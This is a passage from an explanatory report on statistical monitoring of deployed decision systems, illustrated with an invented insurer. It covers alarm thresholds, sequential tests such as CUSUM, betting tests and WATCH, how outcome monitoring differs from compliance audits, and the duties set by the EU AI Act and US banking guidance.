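Experts will see the scores and may override an output only because it scored badly, so Tempest-Walters doesn't intend to use overrides as proof that the scores are right. Experts also examine high-stakes cases more closely, which can raise the override rate for those cases even if the AI makes no more mistakes in them than in others. Two hospitals could therefore report different override rates for the same model because one has more serious cases or shows its doctors the scores more prominently. Nobody has yet tested whether a shared record format would let an analyst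 separate such differences from faults in the model.

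## When a pattern in the records justifies an alarm

Some segment of the invented insurer's claims will have the highest error rate each month, even if the system has no fault. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, measured how much a performance figure can move without such a fault, using a model, retrained every January, that predicts which US homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. The model's AUC varied from month to month between 2004 and 2015. Simulations of those months with the link between scores and repayments held fixed reproduced 78% of the variation. Luck and changes in the mix of loans can therefore account for most of the movement, although the margin of error is wide (57% to 100%).

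### How many outcomes an alarm needs

If the invented insurer's scores are calibrated, its system is right on 92.5% of the claims scored between 0.90 and 0.95. Suppose the true figure is 84%, and an analyst knows the outcomes of 100 of these claims, chosen at random.

The analyst first works out how low the sample figure could fall by chance if the true accuracy were 92.5%. The standard error is √(0.925 × 0.075 ÷ 100), or 2.6 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the figure is more than 1.645 standard errors too low, which here means below 88.2%. If the true accuracy is 84%, the sample will fall below that line about 87% of the time. Statisticians call this probability the test's power. (The calculation uses a normal approximation, which is a little rough for 100 claims.)

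Small falls take far more evidence to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 92.5% to 90.5%, the insurer would need about 1,160 outcomes, which would take almost a year at 100 reviews a month. But it can tolerate missing this fall, because errors would cost £9.50 a claim instead of £7.50, still less than a £10 review. Sequential methods, which test the data as they arrive, also take longer to find small faults. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay depends inversely on how much the change raises the model's average loss.

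### Looking at 160 groups at once

Suppose the invented insurer tests 40 segments under each of 4 versions, which makes 160 groups. If nothing is wrong and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a round of testing will produce eight false alarms on average. If four groups really have fallen to 84%, and each group has 100 known outcomes, the tests will catch three or four of them. The analyst will then have about 11 alarms to investigate, about two-thirds of them false.

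The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the round below 5%, but the power to detect a fall to 84% drops from 87% to about 44%.

False-discovery control is more lenient because it limits the average share of alarms that are false. In the standard version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, the chance of a result at least that bad if nothing has changed. To keep the average false share to 10%, the limit is 0.10 × 1/160 for the smallest p-value, 0.10 × 2/160 for the second smallest, and so on. The analyst finds the last group in the ranking that meets its limit, then flags it and every group ranked before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0019 and 0.0060, and all the others exceed their limits. The fourth limit is 0.0025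 and the fifth is 0.0031, so the analyst flags four groups.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends forms of false-discovery control that also work when many monitors run continuously. But no correction can make up for missing outcomes. The invented insurer's 160 reviews a month would average one per group.

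A monitoring team can get more from small segments by pulling their accuracy figures towards the overall average. If the segments' true accuracies typically differ from the 92.5% average by about 3 points, the average should get about as much weight as 80 outcomes. A segment with 15 right decisions out of 20 then gets an estimate of (15 + 0.925 × 80) ÷ 100, or 89%, instead of 75%. A segment with 300 right out of 400 gets 78%, because its own outcomes carry more weight than the average. This method assumes that segments differ about as much as they usually do, so if a translation tool breaks and ruins one small segment, the estimate will understate the damage.

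The insurer can also choose a few comparisons in advance, such as the newest version, the doubtful score band and the three segments where errors cost most. Testing these five at the 1% level keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, and each test still has 74% power with 100 outcomes. Xu took a similar precaution by registering the hypotheses, time windows and tolerance before downloading the loan records.

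An analyst can still search the other groups for surprises, but should use new outcomes to test anything that turns up. The worst of 160 groups will usually look better the next month even if nothing is changed, because bad luck contributed to its result. Without that test, the insurer could make a useless repair and credit it with the improvement.

### Checking every week

An ordinary test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the analyst looks once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. Someone who runs it every week on that week's outcomes has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). Retesting all the outcomes so far each week is less risky because the samples overlap, but a two-sided test still has nearly a one-in-three chance of a false alarm within the year. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that such a test will eventually raise a false alarm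 on a stable model if the checking never stops.

Sequential tests can check for a fault after every outcome. Two common ones can use the same two likelihood ratios. If a fault lowers the accuracy of the invented insurer's system from 92.5% to 84%, its share of wrong decisions rises from 7.5% to 16%. A wrong decision is then 0.16 ÷ 0.075 = 2.13 times as likely with the fault as without it, and a right decision is 0.84 ÷ 0.925 = 0.91 times as likely.

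A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the logarithms of these ratios:

1. Start at zero.
2. Add 0.76 for each wrong decision and subtract 0.10 for each right one.
3. If the total drops below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen limit, such as 4.

A betting-style test multiplies the ratios instead:

1. Start with an imaginary £1, staked against the claim that accuracy is still 92.5%.
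2. Multiply the money by 2.13 after each wrong decision and by 0.91 after each right one.
3. Raise an alarm when the money reaches £1 ÷ α, where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. For α = 0.05, the limit is £20.

Here is how both would respond to six outcomes:

| Outcome (invented data) | CUSUM | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | £0.91 |
| Wrong | 0.76 | £1.94 |
| Right | 0.66 | £1.76 |
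| Wrong | 1.42 | £3.75 |
| Right | 1.32 | £3.41 |
| Wrong | 2.08 | £7.27 |

The betting test works because the bet is fair when nothing has changed. With 7.5% of decisions wrong, the average multiplier is 0.075 × 2.13 + 0.925 × 0.91, which is about 1. By Ville's inequality, a fair bet has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, however often the analyst checks.

If accuracy is 84% from the start, both tests raise an alarm after 80 to 85 outcomes on average, but they differ when the fault starts later. After 100 outcomes at 92.5%, the £1 will typically have shrunk to about 4p, and a new fault would then need about 155 outcomes to bring it up to £20. The CUSUM can't fall below zero, so the earlier good outcomes don't delay its alarm. But it will certainly raise a false alarm eventually. With a limit of 4, that happens about once every 2,200 outcomes, or about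 every 22 months at 100 reviews a month.

Farran solves the late start by placing a new bet at every outcome. The first stake is half of the £1, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, so the stakes never add up to more than £1 and the 5% limit still holds. The later bets haven't lost money during the good period, but their stakes are small, so they need stronger evidence.

An owner has to choose which kind of problem a monitor should detect. Farran's monitor detects changes in calibration, so it isn't designed to react to scores that have been equally wrong since the first day. If the invented insurer's system had always been right on 84% of the claims it scored around 0.925, this monitor would have no change to detect. The CUSUM above can miss smaller drops in accuracy because it is set up to detect a fall to 84%. At an accuracy of 90.5%, its total still tends to fall towards zero.

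Both calculations also treat the outcomes as independent. If the system misreads the same form on 30 claims from one storm, the calculations count 30 separate errors, although the evidence is closer to that of a single error.

### WATCH and its assumptions

A hard winter could push the invented insurer's accuracy below 92.5% without any fault in the system, because the claims are harder. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, propose a betting test that adjusts for changes in the mix of cases. It works like this:

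1. For each new case, once the outcome is known, the software measures how far off the model's prediction was and ranks that error among the errors on older reference cases. The rank gives a p-value, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed.
2. The software bets on whether the next p-value will be high or low. It makes money only if the p-values start to bunch together.
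3. A second betting test examines the inputs alone. When it detects a new mix of cases, the software starts giving more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new arrivals.
4. The main test raises an alarm when its money has grown by a chosen factor c, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1/c.

The two tests together also suggest a cause. If only the input test reacts, the shift is mild and the software has adapted to it. If only the main test reacts, WATCH diagnoses concept drift, such as the court ruling on flooded basements. If both react, it diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to adjust for. If a flood led to both extra claims and a court ruling, both tests would react, and this last diagnosis could lead the invented insurer to overlook the ruling.

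In experiments on three datasets, including one on medical spending, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect a harmful change. A method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which follows the model's errors directly, took 537 to 803. Both methods had a 1% limit on false alarms. The experiments supplied each outcome right after its prediction, but an insurer could wait months for 116 outcomes unless it paid for reviews.

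The false-alarm limit depends on three assumptions. The first two are that the relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged and that the weights correctly describe how the mix of cases has changed. An alarm means that one of these two has failed, so incorrect weights can look like concept drift. The third assumption, "bag sufficiency", is that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues left this assumption out of the first four versions of the paper, then found a three-case counterexample to their original theorem and corrected the theorem. They note that the assumption holds automatically in the setting they tested, so the experimental results stand.

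Dolin and colleagues are sceptical of the family of methods that WATCH extends. They argue that hospital data rarely meet the methods' assumptions, because patients treated at the same place or time resemble each other. They also argue that the alarms come late and don't separate covariate shift from concept drift. WATCH partly addresses this last problem. They prefer standard tests that compare a sample from before deployment with one from afterwards, and they want such tests to become routine in medicine. A review they cite found that only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

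Their proposal also makes demanding assumptions. Cases within each period must be independent and follow the same distribution, which isn't true of patients in a flu outbreak. The tests for covariate shift and concept drift each assume that the other kind of change is absent. Dolin and colleagues admit that the absence of concept drift usually can't be verified without a separate test. Measuring a fall in performance also requires outcomes, which they call scarce. The invented insurer therefore needs random reviews of automated claims more urgently than it needs to choose between these two approaches.

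### Significant but unimportant

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three models that forecast retail sales, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to measure the distance between the training data and the data in use. With 332,000 cases in each sample, a distance of only 0.0033 was significant at the 5% level.

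On one day the distance for one model's forecasts was 0.065, almost 20 times that limit, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶, but the forecasts stayed about as accurate as before. The other tests also detected changes that didn't matter to the business. By the same formula, the limit would be 0.019 for two months of the invented insurer's claims and 0.19 for two samples of 100. A shift of 0.065 would therefore trigger an alarm for the insurer's claims but not for the smaller samples.

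The study covered less than a month, and none of the three models got noticeably worse in that time, so it can't show whether drift ever gives early warning of a real decline.

The remedy is to decide how large a change has to be before it matters, and then test for a change of that size. Dolin and colleagues test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, instead of whether it has fallen at all. The invented insurer can set its tolerance from its costs. Its break-even point is 90%, so it can tolerate a fall of 2.5 points from 92.5%.

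This stricter question takes more evidence to answer. With 100 outcomes and a true accuracy of 84%, testing against 90% instead of 92.5% lowers the power from 87% to 61%. The insurer needs about 180 outcomes to raise the power to 80%.

### Choosing a response

Engineers can rarely tell from an alarm alone how to respond. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers will leave a website. A sudden drop in visits from younger users sets off an alert. If a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineers should wait. If a competitor's sale has changed what younger users do, the engineers need to retrain the model. If somebody has changed the data format without telling anyone, they need to repair the data feed.

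In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), an alarm indicates that the owner may stop using the model and start retraining it. But if the data feed is broken, retraining would teach the model from corrupt data. The invented insurer could agree in advance on a first response to each finding, and on who is responsible for it:

| Finding | First response | Owner (invented) |
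|---|---|---|
| Scores are too high or too low, but still rank claims well | Recalibrate | Model team |
| Scores are accurate, but costs have changed | Move the threshold | Head of claims |
| A new version does worse on the same claims | Roll back to the old version | Engineering lead |
| One segment fails and the others don't | Reroute that segment to handlers | Claims operations |
| Handlers make more errors as their workload grows | Add reviewers or cut needless escalations | Claims operations |
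| An input is missing or corrupt | Repair the data feed and review affected claims | Data team |
| The law has changed | Update the rules and reopen affected refusals | Legal team |

Some tests can help in choosing between recalibrating a model and reviewing it. Xu uses one monitor to detect changes in the number of early repayments, which call for recalibration, and another to detect a weaker link between scores and repayments, which calls for a review. In data from January 2016 on, the monitor for the number of repayments reached its limit of 20 in January 2018, both for the model retrained every year and for one left unchanged since 2015. The monitor for the link between scores and repayments never reached its limit for either model.

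A more sensitive rule did detect that the link had weakened in the unchanged model by April 2018. This rule guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 20 months apart on average, but when Xu simulated the 116 months of data with a constant link, it raised a false alarm for this model in fewer than 2% of runs. The weakening was probably real, but too small to breach the tolerance Xu had set in advance.

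The insurer can take a cheap, temporary step before it is certain that an alarm is true. Suppose an alarm suggests that accuracy in the doubtful band has fallen to 84%, and the insurer could send all 1,200 of the month's claims in that band to handlers. If the alarm is true, this saves a net £7,200. If it is false and accuracy is still 92.5%, the insurer pays £12,000 for reviews to avoid £9,000 in errors, wasting £3,000. Rerouting is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is true is more than 3,000 ÷ (3,000 + 7,200), or about 29%, provided that the handlers have time for the extra work. Replacing the model would cost more and be harder to undo, so it should require stronger evidence.

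Whoever makes the change should write down the date, the alarm that prompted it, the evidence and the result they expect. The per-decision records will show that the threshold moved from 0.90 to 0.95 on 3 June, but not why, and a successor who doesn't know the reason may move it back.

After the change, the analyst resets the CUSUM to zero and builds a new baseline using only the outcomes of decisions made under the new settings. Outcomes for older decisions will keep arriving for months, so the analyst has to sort them by the date of the decision. For example, if the repair was made in June, the analyst excludes an ombudsman's September ruling on a claim refused in May, because the refusal came before the repair.

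Restarting can hide a gradual decline. If the invented insurer adopts its current accuracy as the new baseline each time, accuracy could drop from 92.5% to 86.5% in three steps of 2 points, none of which exceeds the tolerance. Dolin and colleagues therefore describe a second test, which compares performance with a fixed minimum. For the insurer's doubtful band, that minimum is 90%, and it should change only when the costs do.

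### What practitioners still find difficult

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources on monitoring, including research papers, surveys of practitioners and vendors' websites. The most frequently reported problem, in 31 sources, was finding which part of a system had caused a fault. Gaps in organisation and skills came second, in 30 sources. These include unclear ownership, where nobody knows who should investigate an alarm or approve a repair. Fifteen sources reported badly set alarm thresholds, which produce so many alerts that engineers stop paying attention.

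The counts are an imperfect measure of what troubles practitioners most, because 39 of the 94 sources are websites for monitoring tools, and vendors have a reason to emphasise problems that their products claim to solve. But the complaints about root causes and unclear responsibility also appear in the interviews and surveys.

Naveed and colleagues found that the available tools are much better at detecting problems than at resolving them. Software usually handles detection and alerts, while people still do most of the investigation. Most automated responses either block unacceptable output or retrain the model. Only two sources covered monitoring for concept drift.

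There is also little evidence that monitoring works. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. Naveed and colleagues call for a catalogue that matches diagnosed causes to repairs, much like the table above but based on evidence. They propose that software at first only recommend repairs, then carry them out with a person's approval, and act alone only after its choices have proved correct. They also want researchers to measure whether a repair fixed the original problem, whether it caused problems elsewhere, and how long recovery took.

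## How monitoring differs from a compliance audit

Compliance auditors check whether an organisation has the required controls, documents and procedures, and whether its staff followed them. Monitoring means using records of individual decisions to find out whether the decisions are right often enough. An organisation can do well in an audit while its system makes too many wrong decisions, or the reverse.

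Suppose two copies of the invented insurer run the same system on the same 10,000 claims a month. The first has a complete audit file. A committee approved its 0.90 threshold and signed the minutes, every handler has finished the training, and it keeps logs for longer than any rule requires. But the system is right on only 84% of the 1,200 claims it scores between 0.90 and 0.95, so it gets 192 of them wrong every month.

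The untidy insurer uses a threshold of 0.95. An engineer chose that figure after studying a year of outcomes, but left the company without recording the reasons for the choice. Nobody has updated the risk assessment since 2023, and half the training certificates are missing. But the insurer's reviews and errors cost £42,200 a month, compared with £49,400 at the tidy insurer, and fewer of its customers get a wrong decision.

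An auditor who checked only the controls would pass the tidy insurer and fail the untidy one. An analyst who checked only the outcomes would prefer the untidy one. They disagree because they are doing different jobs:

| | Compliance audit | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the required controls exist, and did staff follow them? | Are the decisions right often enough, given the costs? |
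| Unit examined | Controls, documents and a sample of files | All decisions, grouped by score, version or segment |
| Timing | At set dates, looking back over a period | Continuous, though outcomes arrive late |
| Reader | Regulator, board, client or court | Whoever can change the threshold or the version |
| Failure | A control is missing, or staff ignored it | Errors cost more than the organisation can justify |

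The untidy insurer is still at risk, because a new manager who doesn't know why the threshold is 0.95 could lower it to cut review costs. In this example, only approvals and certificates are missing. If the per-decision records were missing too, nobody could tell that 0.95 was a good threshold.

### Whether a pass says anything about the threshold

The case against relying on audits can be put as a short argument:

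1. An audit tests whether controls exist and whether staff followed them.
2. A system can satisfy every control while its threshold is wrong.
3. Therefore, passing an audit is no evidence that the system is well calibrated.

The opening premise describes audits too narrowly, because some auditors measure results. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor calculate how often the tool selects candidates of each sex and race. These rates don't show whether the tool selected the right candidates.

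Auditors can also re-run or re-examine old decisions, but a sample large enough to check paperwork may be too small to check a threshold. If an auditor re-examined a random 60 of the tidy insurer's automated claims, only about nine would have scores in the doubtful band between 0.90 and 0.95, far too few to show whether those scores are right.

A system with a bad threshold can satisfy every control if the controls are vague. If a rule required insurers to compare accuracy with the break-even point in every score band each quarter, and to act on the result, an insurer with a bad threshold would soon discover the problem. But if the rule only required insurers to "review calibration regularly", the same insurer could comply by reporting an average confidence of 97.2% and an overall accuracy of 96.3%, and leave the threshold unchanged.

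Many organisations assess their compliance with questionnaires, which give even less direct evidence about individual decisions. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar answers can hide different faults. One organisation may have no measure of accuracy, another may test its system properly before release but never check it in use, and a third may monitor the live system without having decided what result would be unacceptable. All three might answer that their accuracy controls are incomplete, but each needs a different fix.

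Driouich and colleagues compiled a list of such gaps under the EU's AI Act and built software to detect them in questionnaire answers. Several of the gaps matter for monitoring, such as missing drift detection, uncalibrated confidence and logs that don't identify the system's version. They also treat "better than baseline" as an inadequate standard, because an organisation needs an absolute level of performance below which it will act.

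The software identified the right type of gap more reliably than simpler methods, with an F1 score of 0.83 against 0.53 for the best of them. But the test covered only 41 answers about nine systems, and two experts supplied the correct labels by annotating the same questionnaire items. The score therefore measures how well the software agrees with experts about what an organisation has written. The tidy insurer could truthfully write that it requires 95% accuracy and checks this every month, and both the experts and the software could accept that answer.

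Even if both premises were correct, they would show only that a pass doesn't prove good calibration, not that a pass is no evidence of it. A pass could be some evidence, because careful firms may tend to have both good paperwork and good thresholds. Suppose 60% of insurers have well-set thresholds, and auditors pass 90% of these and 75% of the others. About 64% of the insurers that pass will then have well-set thresholds, compared with 60% of all insurers, so a pass is very weak evidence.

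An audit that measured performance near the threshold could be much more informative. If auditors still passed 90% of the insurers with good thresholds but only 10% of those with bad ones, 93% of the insurers that passed would have good thresholds. Anyone who relies on an audit certificate therefore needs to know how often the auditor fails a system whose paperwork is in order.

### Compliance evidence and governance evidence

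Solozobov's *Distinguishing Governance from Compliance Evidence* introduced a related distinction. Compliance evidence shows that people followed a process, while governance evidence lets someone reconstruct a decision and judge whether the way it was made was adequate to the risks. At the tidy insurer, a ticked box saying that a handler reviewed a claim is compliance evidence. A record of what the handler saw, what the system had proposed and why the handler changed it would be governance evidence.

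Solozobov requires governance evidence to have three properties:

- Reconstructability means that somebody can work out afterwards how the decision came about.
- Evaluability means that they can judge whether the process was appropriate.
- Contemporaneity means that the evidence dates from the time of the decision, and that nobody assembled it later for an investigation.

Reconstructing a decision is different from evaluating it. A log may hold everything needed to run the model again and get the same answer without showing whether the right data were available or whether the model suited that kind of case. An insurer that can exactly reproduce its refusal of a claim for a flooded basement still hasn't shown that the refusal was reasonable.

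Solozobov mainly argues that automated systems can become too fast, large and opaque for the arrangements meant to govern them, so governance evidence decays while the compliance documents remain. He calls this "structural accountability collapse". It can happen because nobody captures the necessary data, nobody can say who was responsible, nobody can reconstruct the logic, or the people in charge learn about outcomes too late. The last cause is closest to the failures that monitoring is meant to prevent.

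However, an organisation can have good governance evidence and still make bad decisions. Solozobov deliberately separates whether an organisation can reconstruct its decisions from whether they were right, so that the organisation can assess its records even when no outcomes are available. His monitoring paper applies the same principle to its proposed alerts, which sound when the evidence about a type of decision is no longer good enough to defend it. Such an alert might sound if handlers stopped giving reasons for their overrides, but it would not sound if the tidy insurer kept perfect records of its 192 monthly errors.

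All of this rests on one author's conceptual framework. Solozobov is an independent researcher, and his papers on the record format, the sufficiency of evidence and monitoring without outcomes all build on his original distinction. He acknowledges that nobody has tested how widely the framework applies. When he compared four kinds of system, he scored them against his own schema.

The objection is stronger against some parts of the framework than others. A definition doesn't need an experiment, and an organisation can plainly hold a signed form without being able to explain a decision. But the claim that governance evidence tends to decay while compliance documents survive is about what happens in real organisations, and supporting it would require following the records of several of them over time.

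*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) treats compliance monitoring as separate from functionality monitoring. Functionality monitoring measures whether a system continues to work as intended, while compliance monitoring measures whether it adheres to laws, standards and other rules. The report's other four categories of monitoring cover infrastructure, human factors, security and large-scale effects on society. The report, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies.

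The two kinds of monitoring were also difficult for different reasons. People concerned with functionality mostly knew what they wanted to measure but lacked good methods, reliable outcomes and agreed baselines. People concerned with compliance mostly had trouble working out what to look for, because the rules change and differ between countries. At the invented insurer, the analysts know they need to measure accuracy in each score band but have too few outcomes to do so, while the compliance officer can easily check whether a log exists but may not know which country's law requires it.

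Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and their report collects expert opinion rather than setting a standard. Still, it is better evidence for the broad distinction between compliance and performance than a single author's framework could be. It is weaker evidence for Solozobov's version, which distinguishes compliance from the ability to reconstruct and evaluate decisions.

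*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight of AI by who does it. In real-time oversight, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient. In systemic oversight, a developer watches for drift across many patients and retrains the model. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces regulations and contracts. But in the paper's example of compliance oversight, the officer relies on patients' reports when ordering developers to retrain a model, so the officer also acts on evidence about performance.

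They also warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A handler who has 20 seconds for each claim and needs a manager's permission to disagree would satisfy a rule requiring a human to review every refusal.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

Some laws make monitoring itself part of compliance. The four most relevant articles of the EU's AI Act distinguish the provider, which develops an AI system or puts its name on one, from the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that rents a system is a deployer, and one that builds its own for internal use is both a provider and a deployer.

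| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system to log relevant events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime |

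All four apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, but not settling ordinary insurance claims. The four therefore probably wouldn't apply to the invented insurer's claims system, even if the insurer operated in the EU.

Article 12 requires the logs to record events relevant to the provider's monitoring under Article 72 and the deployer's under Article 26, but it doesn't list a confidence score or a threshold. Driouich and colleagues check, among other things, whether a log lacks any of six fields: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. A log could contain all six and still be useless for checking calibration. Many outcomes also take longer to arrive than the six-month minimum for keeping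 logs.

The main monitoring duty is in the EU AI Act's chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*. Article 72 requires providers to gather and analyse performance data "actively and systematically", which is much more than keeping a document on file. But the stated purpose is to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include an appropriate level of accuracy. A system that met its declared overall accuracy of 95% could satisfy that requirement while making serious errors in cases just above its decision threshold.

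The Act also gives this duty to the party least likely to know the outcomes. If a lender rents a credit model, the lender learns who defaults, but the supplier doesn't unless the lender shares that data. Article 72 allows deployers to provide the data but doesn't require them to.

As of December 2026, these duties have little practical effect. The European Union postponed the relevant parts of the Act in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Articles 12, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 72 wasn't postponed and formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements against which a provider would evaluate it were postponed.

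The National Law Review cautions against treating the amendment as a general pause, since other parts of the Act already apply. The delay for high-risk systems happened mainly because the supporting standards weren't ready. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one such standard, which covers the provider's quality management system. A provider could therefore get guidance on its procedures before it had an official standard for accuracy or logging.

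If a lender puts a system into service before the rules start, they will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. This could discourage maintenance, because a private lender that expects a redesign to bring its model under the Act has a reason to leave the model alone, even if it has begun to drift. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

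The amendment also made the template for providers' monitoring plans voluntary. The original Act required the European Commission to impose a template by February 2026, but the Commission must now publish guidance that includes a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. This lets providers adapt their monitoring to their own systems, but outsiders will find it harder to compare results across providers.

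### Guidance for US banks

US banking regulators have long expected banks to check their models against outcomes. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7, with a shorter document. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If results stay outside the limits a bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The bank should also keep checking whether the model performs as expected when the bank's products, clients or markets change.

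The guidance treats internal audit as a separate job. Auditors would generally not build or validate models. They would assess whether the bank's model management is rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow its policies. At the tidy insurer, analysts would produce the reliability table, and auditors would assess whether it is adequate and, if they did the job well, object that it has only one row.

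However, the guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. It covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI. A bank that uses an AI agent to score loan applications is therefore directed to rely on its own risk management, without the advice on outcomes analysis that it would get for a logistic regression model. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the regulators, announced plans to ask banks for information about their use of generative and agentic AI.

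The guidance is also not binding, and the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### A study of 480 incidents

Nobody knows how many organisations monitor their AI systems after deployment. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) studied 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They selected these from 1,365 records, leaving out cases such as scams and copyright disputes, and searched the reports and accompanying data for evidence that the organisations had done what the AI Act, the GDPR and a voluntary NIST framework call for. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found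 no evidence of the post-market monitoring described in Article 72 of the AI Act.

Mumtaz and colleagues label these incidents "non-compliant", which is misleading, although they say they are not making legal judgements. The incidents date from before the high-risk duties took effect, and by the study's count the GDPR applied to only 219 of the 480, which suggests that many happened outside the reach of EU law.

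The absence of public evidence also doesn't prove that no monitoring took place. The coding relied on an automated search for words about monitoring, mostly in reports written by outsiders. Suppose a newspaper revealed that the invented insurer had refused valid claims for flooded basements. The article probably wouldn't mention that analysts had been reviewing 160 automated claims a month, because the reporter wouldn't know about the reviews and readers wouldn't be interested in them. The study's method would then find no evidence of monitoring, even though the insurer had been doing it.

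The incidents are also not a random sample of deployed systems, because effective monitoring lets firms fix faults before they become public. Suppose 100 firms monitor their systems, 100 don't, and each has one serious fault. If the firms that monitor fix 80 of their faults before anyone outside notices, the public will hear of 20 incidents from them and 100 from the others. Firms without monitoring would then account for 83% of the known incidents but only half of the firms.

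The study classed 21 of the 24 incidents that organisations discovered through their own monitoring (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with the AI Act, compared with only 5.3% of the 456 incidents that outsiders discovered. This comparison is partly circular. The study decided whether monitoring had taken place partly by how the incident was discovered, so an incident found by internal monitoring was likely to count as evidence of that monitoring.

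Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that 24 is a small number, that firms with monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses faults that firms fixed quietly. They suggest checking the automated coding against expert judgements in future. The study does show that public reports seldom let an outsider tell whether anyone was monitoring a system when it failed. Finding out requires access to the organisation's own records, which an auditor can have.

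### What auditors can do that analysts can't

The main advantage of an outside auditor is independence. At the hypothetical insurer, the people who would measure the system's errors work for the people who chose its threshold. An outside auditor has less to lose by reporting that the threshold is wrong, although a firm that wants to be rehired isn't completely independent either.

Audits also make organisations easier to compare. If one insurer reports that 3.7% of its automated decisions were wrong and another reports 0.5%, the first may be worse, or it may have reviewed a random sample while the second counted only successful appeals. An auditor who applies the same definitions to both can tell which explanation is right. Monitoring usually doesn't allow such comparisons, because each organisation designs it around its own costs, outcomes and kinds of case.

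Some faults never appear in decision records. Participants in NIST's workshops worried about employees who use AI tools on personal accounts without their employer's knowledge. If a handler at the invented insurer pasted customers' claims into such a tool, no record would reach the analysts, and their charts would look normal. An auditor might find out by interviewing staff and comparing the official list of systems with the ones people use. A well-calibrated system can also be unlawful. For example, it might use medical data that the insurer had no right to hold, and that data might even make it more accurate.

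Legal duties also give organizations a reason to pay for the records. One workshop participant said that monitoring tools needed buy-in from customers, because otherwise nobody had a reason to pay for them. A manager may refuse to fund a database that could reveal expensive mistakes but will fund one that the law requires. Once the database exists, adding a score and a threshold to each entry costs very little.

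However, audits can also slow work down. Another participant complained that compliance had become so burdensome that an organisation could take months to approve a field study that was exempt from full ethical review. If the invented insurer's analysts needed the same paperwork to review 160 old claims as to launch a new product, they would do fewer reviews.

### When records become evidence

If the insurer's reliability table reveals the errors in its doubtful band in March, and 100 of the 192 wrong decisions each month are refusals of valid claims, then waiting until September to act means refusing about 600 more valid claims. Those customers' lawyers could use the table as evidence that the insurer knew about the problem when it refused them.

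This gives an organisation a reason not to look for errors. It can avoid measuring them, delete records as soon as the law allows, or keep its findings out of writing. Rao and colleagues cite legal exposure as one reason why companies disclose little about their models. The amended AI Act also gives authorities that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, access to documentation through the market regulator. The regulator can request it from a provider or deployer.

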